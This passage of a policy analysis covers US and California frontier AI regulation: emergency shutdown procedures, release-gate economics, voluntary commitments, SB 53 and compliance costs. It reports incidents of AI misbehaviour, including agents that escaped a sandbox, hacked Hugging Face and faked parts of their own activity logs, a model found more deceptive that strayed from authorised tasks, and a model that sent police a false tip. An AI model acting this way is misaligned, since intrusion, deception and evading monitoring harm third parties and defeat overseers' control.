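The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July text has been before two House committees since its introduction. The procedure applies when there is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given help with a weapon beyond what people could find publicly, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

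Applying this procedure to Fable 5 shows how much it would change. If the commerce secretary had issued a provisional order on 12 June 2026, events could have gone as follows:

1. The secretary would have given Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, or explained in writing why the danger was too urgent for that.
2. Congress would have received a copy of the order by 15 June.
3. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing. The secretary would have had to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it.
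4. The secretary would have had to decide within 30 days of the request, so by 22 July at the latest.
5. The provisional order would have lapsed by 27 July, unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order.
6. A final order would have lasted 90 days, with each renewal requiring a new finding. Anthropic could have challenged it in the federal district court in Washington.

This is far more protection than Anthropic had, but it has gaps. The official who issued the order would also decide the outcome of the hearing, either himself or through an appointee. In federal contracting, "adequate evidence" means only enough to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than "more likely than not". No court could normally review the order for up to 45 days, a long time in a market where rivals release models every few weeks. Even then, the judge would ask whether the decision was arbitrary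 or unlawful, not whether it was correct.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's emergency section as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control order on those grounds would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. But an administration could still use export controls by citing foreign espionage or a smaller danger. Congress could close this gap by defining which models and risks the export-control law may still cover.

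The high trigger creates the opposite problem. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, observes that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" applies only to catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face intrusion was a cyberattack without human oversight, but to stop the model, officials would have had to argue that it showed a material risk of an attack costing at least $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Rep. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has lower triggers, which Politico lists as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, loss of control, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order. The Hugging Face case would easily have met the loss-of-control trigger. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, adds that companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model and cut off its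 users, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

Anthropic's own draft bill would involve judges much earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reported that a court would issue the 45-day order. That would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but it would be slower. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The draft's leak put Anthropic on the defensive, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Judges in other fields issue urgent orders within hours, so involving a court need not cause a serious delay. Much depends on whether officials could act alone for the first day or two while they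 prepared their case.

The Senate talks are harder to assess. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models and the company could go to federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power officials would have. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a bipartisan bill might arrive within a week. Nearly three months later, none of the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues identified came from these talks.

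Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of those three, partly because models would have to meet government standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the bill's sponsors describe its emergency power as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger", and they promise due process. That trigger is more flexible than a count of 50 casualties and easier to abuse, so the hearing and appeal rules would matter more than they do in the FRONTIER Act. Commerce could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill passed, long before most of its other measures took effect.

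California could legislate sooner than Congress. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Of the other proposals in the table, only the SAFE AI Act comes as close to regulating the pace of development.

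Legislators would still have to write the trigger, the standard of proof and the appeal into a statute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start in January and to include "real shutdown authority", according to *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of favourable reactions. The collection also includes Bullock, who had expected the shutdown proposal to be "kind of silly" but found its advice on emergency powers useful.

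### When a release gate is worth its cost

Emergency powers apply to the rare model that frightens officials. A release gate applies to every covered model, so its costs recur even when nothing is wrong. An illustrative calculation shows what it would have to achieve. Let

- *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous (1%);
- *d* the chance that testing detects the danger (60%);
- *f* the chance of a false alarm on a harmless model (5%);
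- *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a model ($2 billion);
- *D* the cost of the delay while testers work ($0.3 billion);
- *H* the harm that blocking a dangerous model averts.

The gate pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W* + *D*.

The right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.05 × $2 billion + $0.3 billion, or $0.399 billion per model. Dividing by *p* × *d*, which is 0.006, gives a break-even point of $66.5 billion. If a dangerous model would do less harm than that, the gate costs more than it saves. The calculation leaves out any good the dangerous model would have done, so the true break-even point is somewhat higher.

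The break-even point moves a great deal when the chance of danger or the cost of delay changes:

| Chance that a model is dangerous | Delay costs $0.05 billion | Delay costs $0.3 billion | Delay costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $250 billion | $667 billion | $1,833 billion |
| 1% | $25 billion | $66.5 billion | $183 billion |
| 5% | $4.8 billion | $13 billion | $36.5 billion |

The chance that a model is dangerous matters most, and nobody can estimate it well. At 5%, the gate is worth having if it would prevent an accident as costly as a bad hurricane, but at 0.1% it would have to prevent a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments have more control over the cost of delay, which testers could cut sharply by starting on saved copies of the model during training or by working in parallel with the developer's own final checks. Reducing false alarms helps less,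 because halving them lowers the original break-even point only to about $58 billion.

False alarms are still a serious problem for the companies affected. Among 1,000 models, ten would be dangerous and the gate would catch six, but it would also stop about 50 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten blocked models would be harmless. A first failure should therefore lead to a short hold and a second test, not a permanent ban. If the second test were independent of the first, caught 90% of the dangerous models and had the same false-alarm rate, about two-thirds of the models that failed both would be dangerous. The law would need to fund the second test and set a deadline for it, or temporary holds would become permanent in practice.

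The formula can also compare a gate with an emergency power. Suppose officials without routine tests would notice 20% of dangerous models, wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and delay no others. The benefits of an emergency power would then exceed its costs when the harm averted is more than about $10 billion. The gate is better only above about $95 billion, when catching more dangerous models justifies delaying all the others. On these numbers, an emergency power is justified under a wider range of beliefs about AI than a gate, which is justified mainly for someone who takes very large disasters seriously.

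Both figures are based on the assumption that blocking a model prevents the harm. If a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model, blocking only postpones it. The formula also leaves out a possible benefit. A gate may improve even models that never fail it, because developers that expect a strict test have reason to fix problems beforehand.

### Drug approval as a precedent

People often compare a gate to drug approval. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective, and the company must supply the evidence. The FRONTIER Act follows some of the same reasoning, because verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

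The analogy with drug approval fails in several places. Developers keep changing their models, whereas a medicine stays the same molecule after approval. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better, which a drug cannot do. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and some of its users will try to cause harm. A standard drug review takes most of a year, and newer models may overtake a frontier model in that time. Finally, a model still under development might break into another company's computers, a risk that an experimental drug in a laboratory does not pose.

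A less well-known part of drug law fits better. If a medicine already on sale is an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately but must then offer the manufacturer a prompt hearing. The secretary did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. By then, doctors had years of evidence of deaths from the drug, whereas officials who suspend an AI model may have only test results and one or two incidents.

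## How voluntary commitments and disclosure laws have worked

Release gates and shutdown powers are still mostly proposals in the United States, but voluntary commitments and disclosure laws are already in use. AI companies made their first joint safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and California's disclosure law has been in force since January 2026. Companies now publish far more about safety than they did three years ago, though there is much less evidence that what they publish restrains what they do.

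### The White House and Seoul promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, share information about dangers, protect unreleased weights and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

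The original wording applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version instead applied to models more powerful than the same company's previous best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the eight commitments. They searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found public evidence that a company had done what it promised.

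The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 60%.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment, because only the commitment to report on models required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. Several of the 11 companies also barely train models of their own, and Meta gives its weights away.

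The high scores also need careful interpretation, because they may reflect what companies were already doing. OpenAI hired outsiders to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do that kind of testing. Nobody scored the companies' behaviour before the commitments, so the study can't show whether signing changed it. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a promise, each company publish a report listing what it did to keep it.

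The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, so about 40% of the signatories had not met the commitment to publish, which is the easiest one to check.

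Promises to pause development have been the hardest to keep. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause as models approached certain danger levels. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check its finding by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' published frameworks. This is the clearest evidence so far for the view that companies drop voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

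The Future of Life Institute's scorecards also record some progress. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that more companies were evaluating their models for severe risks, but described the outside reviews as far from independent. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It said the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds or did not make clear who could decide to stop a release. The timing suggests that upcoming binding rules did more than the Seoul deadline to produce frameworks.

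### Models released without their safety reports

A system card is useful mainly when people are deciding whether to use a new model, and in 2025 several arrived late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, which had signed only the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later.

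None of these companies had to admit to breaking a promise, because the White House text called for reports on "significant" releases without defining the word. Each company could decide for itself whether a release counted. The delays show that a promise with an undefined term is least effective when a company is in a hurry, though there is no sign that they harmed anyone.

California's law now requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, so publishing the report three weeks late would be a violation. Of the voluntary commitments that have become law, this is the easiest to check, because a journalist can compare the report's publication date with the model's release date.

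### What California and New York require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the bill that New York's legislature first passed because it required safety protocols to be reasonable, whereas California's law sets no standard that a protocol must meet. Hochul negotiated an amendment as a condition of signing, and after it became law in March 2026, New York's law was closely aligned with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

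| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for some employees | No provisions |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
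| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under California's law, a company's framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly summarises as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights and governs its own use of its models. The company can choose almost any safety practices, but the attorney general can penalise it for not following the ones it publishes.

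Some of the information goes only to the state. The largest developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can sue an employer that retaliates and recover their legal fees. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general employment law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow definition to late amendments to the bill. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

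Supporters of the narrow design defend it as a way to learn. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that experts have not agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour, and that disclosure will produce the information legislators need to write better rules. Bailey's (2026) American Enterprise Institute report, *Regulating the Frontier*, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's purpose similarly. If the law is meant to help people learn, it should be judged by what officials and the public have learned from it.

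### California's first year

The public still knows little about how many reports the state receives. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027, and that summary will be anonymous. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

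The Hugging Face intrusion was the first serious test of the reporting duty, and OpenAI did not have to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is killed or injured as a result;
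- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last of these could have applied. It arguably did, because the evaluation was designed to draw out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, yet the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. METR and the research group Redwood Research published that detail only in late August, after Snow had spoken. A spokesperson for his office still told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

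The public learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, which noticed the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own tests. OpenAI then published an account and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, which was more than any law required. But the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their report but noted that it hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. Because the company sets the terms of a voluntary investigation, even an honest and expert one can leave out what most concerns a regulator.

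Other incidents fell outside SB 53. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case in May in which agents hijacked a German website. The lack of such reports from other developers proves little, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that has had no accidents from one that has kept quiet about them. Legislators could fix this part of the law by adding a category for any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, including while the developer is testing it.

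### OpenAI's detailed framework and xAI's sparse one

The best-documented dispute over compliance concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published the framework that SB 53 requires. It promised to assess each new model for hacking, for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the system cards for three later releases gave no tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times.

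OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied. The company had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, which had just happened at Hugging Face. A court might accept that OpenAI did equivalent work under another name for the other risk categories. That defence seems harder to apply to loss of control, unless the company made an assessment that it didn't publish.

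The possible penalty is small. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the smallest subject to the heavier duties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour and a half. The reputational damage may be greater. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is already investigating the Hugging Face hack, and that investigation will be better evidence of whether the state can enforce SB 53 than the size of the fine is.

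xAI has much less to fear from a complaint of this kind, because its framework promises less. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI credit in December 2025 for setting numerical thresholds, but found that the framework covered few risks and did not specify what the company would do if a model crossed one. The thresholds could be generous, too. The version that xAI published in August 2025 would accept a model that lied in just under half the cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. The number is precise, and anyone can check it, but it hardly constrains the company.

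SB 53 therefore gives developers an incentive to promise little. OpenAI has been accused of breaking its detailed promises, while a company that promises almost nothing can comply fully. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that the law does not stop a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer can also withdraw an awkward commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, although it must explain any material change within 30 days. This incentive may be one reason companies softened their promises to pause as the law approached, but competition would also have pushed them to do so, and no public evidence separates the two causes.

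The contrast still has some value for customers and legislators. Before the law, xAI could have published nothing, and nobody could have compared its policy with OpenAI's or criticized it as Bullock did. A hospital choosing between two models can consider how detailed each company's framework is, though there is little sign yet that buyers do.

A minimum standard would prevent developers from reducing their legal exposure by leaving commitments out of their frameworks. The law could list the risks that every framework must cover and require the developer to state, for each risk, what result would stop a release and who would make that decision. Developers would still choose the tests and the thresholds.

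### Voluntary testing under the June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 applied the lighter approach to testing itself. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. The order set out roughly this sequence:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop secret benchmarks for hacking ability.
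2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer and the agencies choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
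5. The developer releases the model to the public.

The 30 days are a maximum. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a company that handed over its model two days early would still be taking part, and an earlier plan for a 90-day review was dropped. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, calling that "government overreach".

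The benchmarks concern hacking, so the order adds little on biological weapons or deception. CAISI's separate agreements with major developers, which are likewise voluntary and began under President Biden, also cover biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for putting this into practice. It was still unpublished in September, so outsiders had no official account of which companies took part, how long the government tested each model or how dangerous a model had to be to be covered. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate but does not have to publish them.

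There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret: a published hacking test could teach criminals the techniques it contains, and developers might train their models on it. Neither reason applies to the names of the participating companies or the number of days the testers had. If the government published both, readers could judge whether a clean result came from three weeks of testing or one afternoon.

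The order against Fable 5, which followed ten days later, also makes it hard to treat this programme as a test of voluntary cooperation. The government lifted the export controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video caption in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). If that account is right, official pressure changed the protections on a frontier model within about a month, which no voluntary commitment has clearly done. The pressure worked because the government had the power to compel compliance. Supporters of lighter rules can still argue that the threat was enough and that a permanent licensing system would have added nothing, but they can't credit the result to cooperation alone.

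### A new set of promises

The accord of 29 September used the same method as in 2023, with fewer companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on them for four of its goals (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the original report). Each company must hire auditors and write control standards. It must also set up an internal safety team by the end of December and, a month later, an independent committee to review its compliance with the accord.

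Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from the 2023 commitments, and the new accord follows them unevenly. One was to tailor promises to particular kinds of company. That is easier with six signatories than with 16, though one of the six, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Another was to word the promises precisely, and the accord's dates help with that. But the new controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting.

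Their last recommendation was public verification, which outside auditors could provide if the companies publish the results. The six-month progress report that Wang and colleagues proposed would be due at the end of March 2027 and would cost the companies almost nothing to write.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day before the accord, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the best evidence that a company will restrain itself. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

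OpenAI gave up a planned launch because it disliked the results of its own tests, although no American law required it to stop and competition was strong. This case counts against the claim that developers will always put a release ahead of safety. It also suggests that alignment tests can influence a decision before outsiders have agreed on a pass mark, since a developer can compare a new model with its own previous ones.

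But OpenAI made the decision under unusual pressure. It was under investigation in California over the Hugging Face hack, and senators were negotiating a bill that might let the government block models. This gave the company a strong interest in showing that it could police itself, and it might decide differently under less pressure. The delay was also short, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in November. A developer would find it much harder to keep to its safety standards if doing so meant a year without a new product.

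Outsiders also can't check the decision, because they don't know how far GPT-6.1 fell short or whether earlier models with similar results were released. Shelving a release doesn't prevent staff from using the model inside the company, where the summer's most serious incident began. A rule requiring developers to record each decision to release or withhold a model, with the test results behind it, would let an inspector see whether withholding GPT-6.1 was normal practice or an exception.

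### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Another weakness is that companies can be slow to detect and report incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did no known damage to a murder inquiry. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

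The delay is evidence against relying on companies to notice and disclose their own accidents. Either step, or both, may have been slow, and the remedies differ. A legal deadline would have helped if Anthropic knew about the tip for weeks before telling anyone. But it would have achieved little if Anthropic took weeks to discover what its model had done, because California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident. In that case, a better remedy would be a duty to monitor what models do on the live internet and to keep logs that someone reads promptly.

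SB 53 would not have required a report in either case, since nobody was hurt and a false tip is far from a catastrophe. Anthropic volunteered the information and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Because it disclosed the most, it attracted criticism that a more secretive rival would have avoided. A reporting duty that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

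In this case, a fairly small failure went undetected or unreported for two months at a company that takes safety more seriously than most. That is a reason to doubt that developers would always catch a worse failure quickly, though the case provides little evidence about catastrophic risk.

### From evidence to heavier duties

A proportionate approach is supposed to add duties as evidence of risk grows, and California has begun to do that. The Hugging Face hack happened in July, the legislature questioned officials in August, and by November the state had recommendations for stronger measures. Besides the shutdown power, they include independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Four months from the hack to a detailed proposal is quick for any government. However, the evidence that prompted officials to act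 came from the victim, the company and independent researchers, not from any report that SB 53 required.

Turning proposals into duties takes longer. A Californian bill normally takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A law passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, about 18 months after the hack. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Two laws that California has already passed require the state to publish criteria for approving voluntary auditors by May 2027 and to register AI auditors from 2029, but neither makes a developer hire an auditor.

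Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have avoided this delay. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead.

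Wiener was running for Congress when he made that claim, and a law that covers an incident may not prevent it. OpenAI already had the warning signs in May and carried on with its evaluation. An auditor making annual checks might have required a rule for stopping, or might have approved the company's plans a few months before they failed. The veto's effect on what officials know is clearer. If audits had begun at the start of 2026, California would now have some evidence about whether auditors find such weaknesses, and could use it to decide what to require next.

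## What mandatory duties cost developers and competition

Officials would learn more from outside audits and tests than they do from disclosure laws, but developers would have to bear the expense. Paperwork takes staff time, testing requires experts and computers, and a wait before release shortens the period when a new model sells best. Binding duties can also deter companies from entering the market. The loss of models that would otherwise have been trained or published doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

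The significance of these costs depends on how much a model costs to develop. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, projects that the cost per model will rise from hundreds of millions of dollars today to $1–3 billion by late 2027. Epoch AI found that hardware accounts for 47–67% of development costs and research staff for 29–49%. The examples below assume a leading model that costs $500 million.

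### Paperwork and testing

The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reports would take about 330 hours per company. At $200 an hour, that comes to $67,000, or roughly 0.01% of the cost of a $500 million model. According to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department its figure was far too low. The highest estimate he cites is $570,000 to $815,500 a year, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who doesn't run a frontier laboratory. Even the top of that range is only 0.16% of the cost of a $500 million model.

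Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. For the same Commerce rule, one estimated 280 hours in the first year and another 1,140, so the exercise is mainly useful for showing how uncertain such guesses are. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he applies the method to an early version of the RAISE Act that still required outside audits, and estimates 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or at most $562,000 at the same hourly rate. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's audit office that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

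Testing costs more than reporting. The most detailed public estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the toughest of the draft EU rules then under negotiation. It assumed a developer would hire five extra people at San Francisco salaries for several months, pay outside evaluators and fail the first outside evaluation.

| | Model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
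|---|---|---|
| Extra internal tests | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside tests | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality control | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share | 0.42% | 0.07% |

These percentages are probably too low. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, and it counted the full price of the chips, though a developer can reuse them for its next model. If the developer rented chips at $2 an hour, as in an earlier example, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would cost about $139 million, and compliance would cost about 1% of that. The budget for outside tests also looks small now that AISI has spent five months building a single hacking test.

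Critics of the EU Act cite much higher costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports compliance estimates as high as €400,000 for one system, or 17% of development costs. Those two figures match only if the system costs about €2.4 million to develop. They may be reasonable for a small company that sells regulated software, but 17% of a $500 million model would be $85 million, and nobody has explained what a developer would spend it on.

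A deliberately expensive regime gives a better idea of the upper limit on costs. Suppose testing and documents cost ten times The Future Society's estimate, paperwork costs $0.8 million, and each developer pays a flat fee of $8.3 million, a twelfth of a $100 million fund for outside testers. The second company in this comparison has just crossed the European threshold. It spends about $14 million renting chips for its training run, and staff and experiments bring the total to $40 million. For simplicity, these figures treat a euro as worth a dollar.

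| | Leading developer | Company just above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the model | $500 million | $40 million |
| The Future Society's estimate | $1.4 million (0.3%) | $1.0 million (2.5%) |
| Expensive regime | $23 million (4.6%) | $19 million (47%) |

The leading developer could afford either regime. The smaller company could afford the cheaper one, but the more expensive one would add nearly half to its costs, because most of the compliance cost is the same for a smaller model. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training a model at the threshold but not auditors' salaries, so compliance becomes a larger share of the total. A legislature that wants demanding tests therefore needs a higher threshold than it would for a notice alone, or a fee that rises with the size of the company.

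### The price of waiting

Delay can cost a developer far more than the tests. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins fall, so every week of delay leaves the company less time to earn its money back.

A delay costs a developer much more when its competitors don't have to wait too. Suppose a new model that cost $500 million to develop earns $50 million a week after running costs, for the 20 weeks before competitors match it. If officials hold it for four weeks while rivals keep to their own schedules, the developer loses $200 million, or 40% of what it spent on the model. If a rule delays every rival's models by the same four weeks, the profitable period starts later but lasts just as long. The developer then loses only about four weeks' interest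 on $1 billion, or $8 million at 10% a year. Customers are worse off in both cases, since they wait a month for a better model. But much of the $200 million is not a loss to society, because customers spend it on competitors' products.

The American interventions of June 2026 were costly because they applied to individual companies. Besides the order against Anthropic's Fable 5, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Ball worries more broadly about investment in data centres, which assumes that American companies can sell AI to almost the whole world. If officials might limit a model to a hundred approved customers, investors have less reason to fund data centres.

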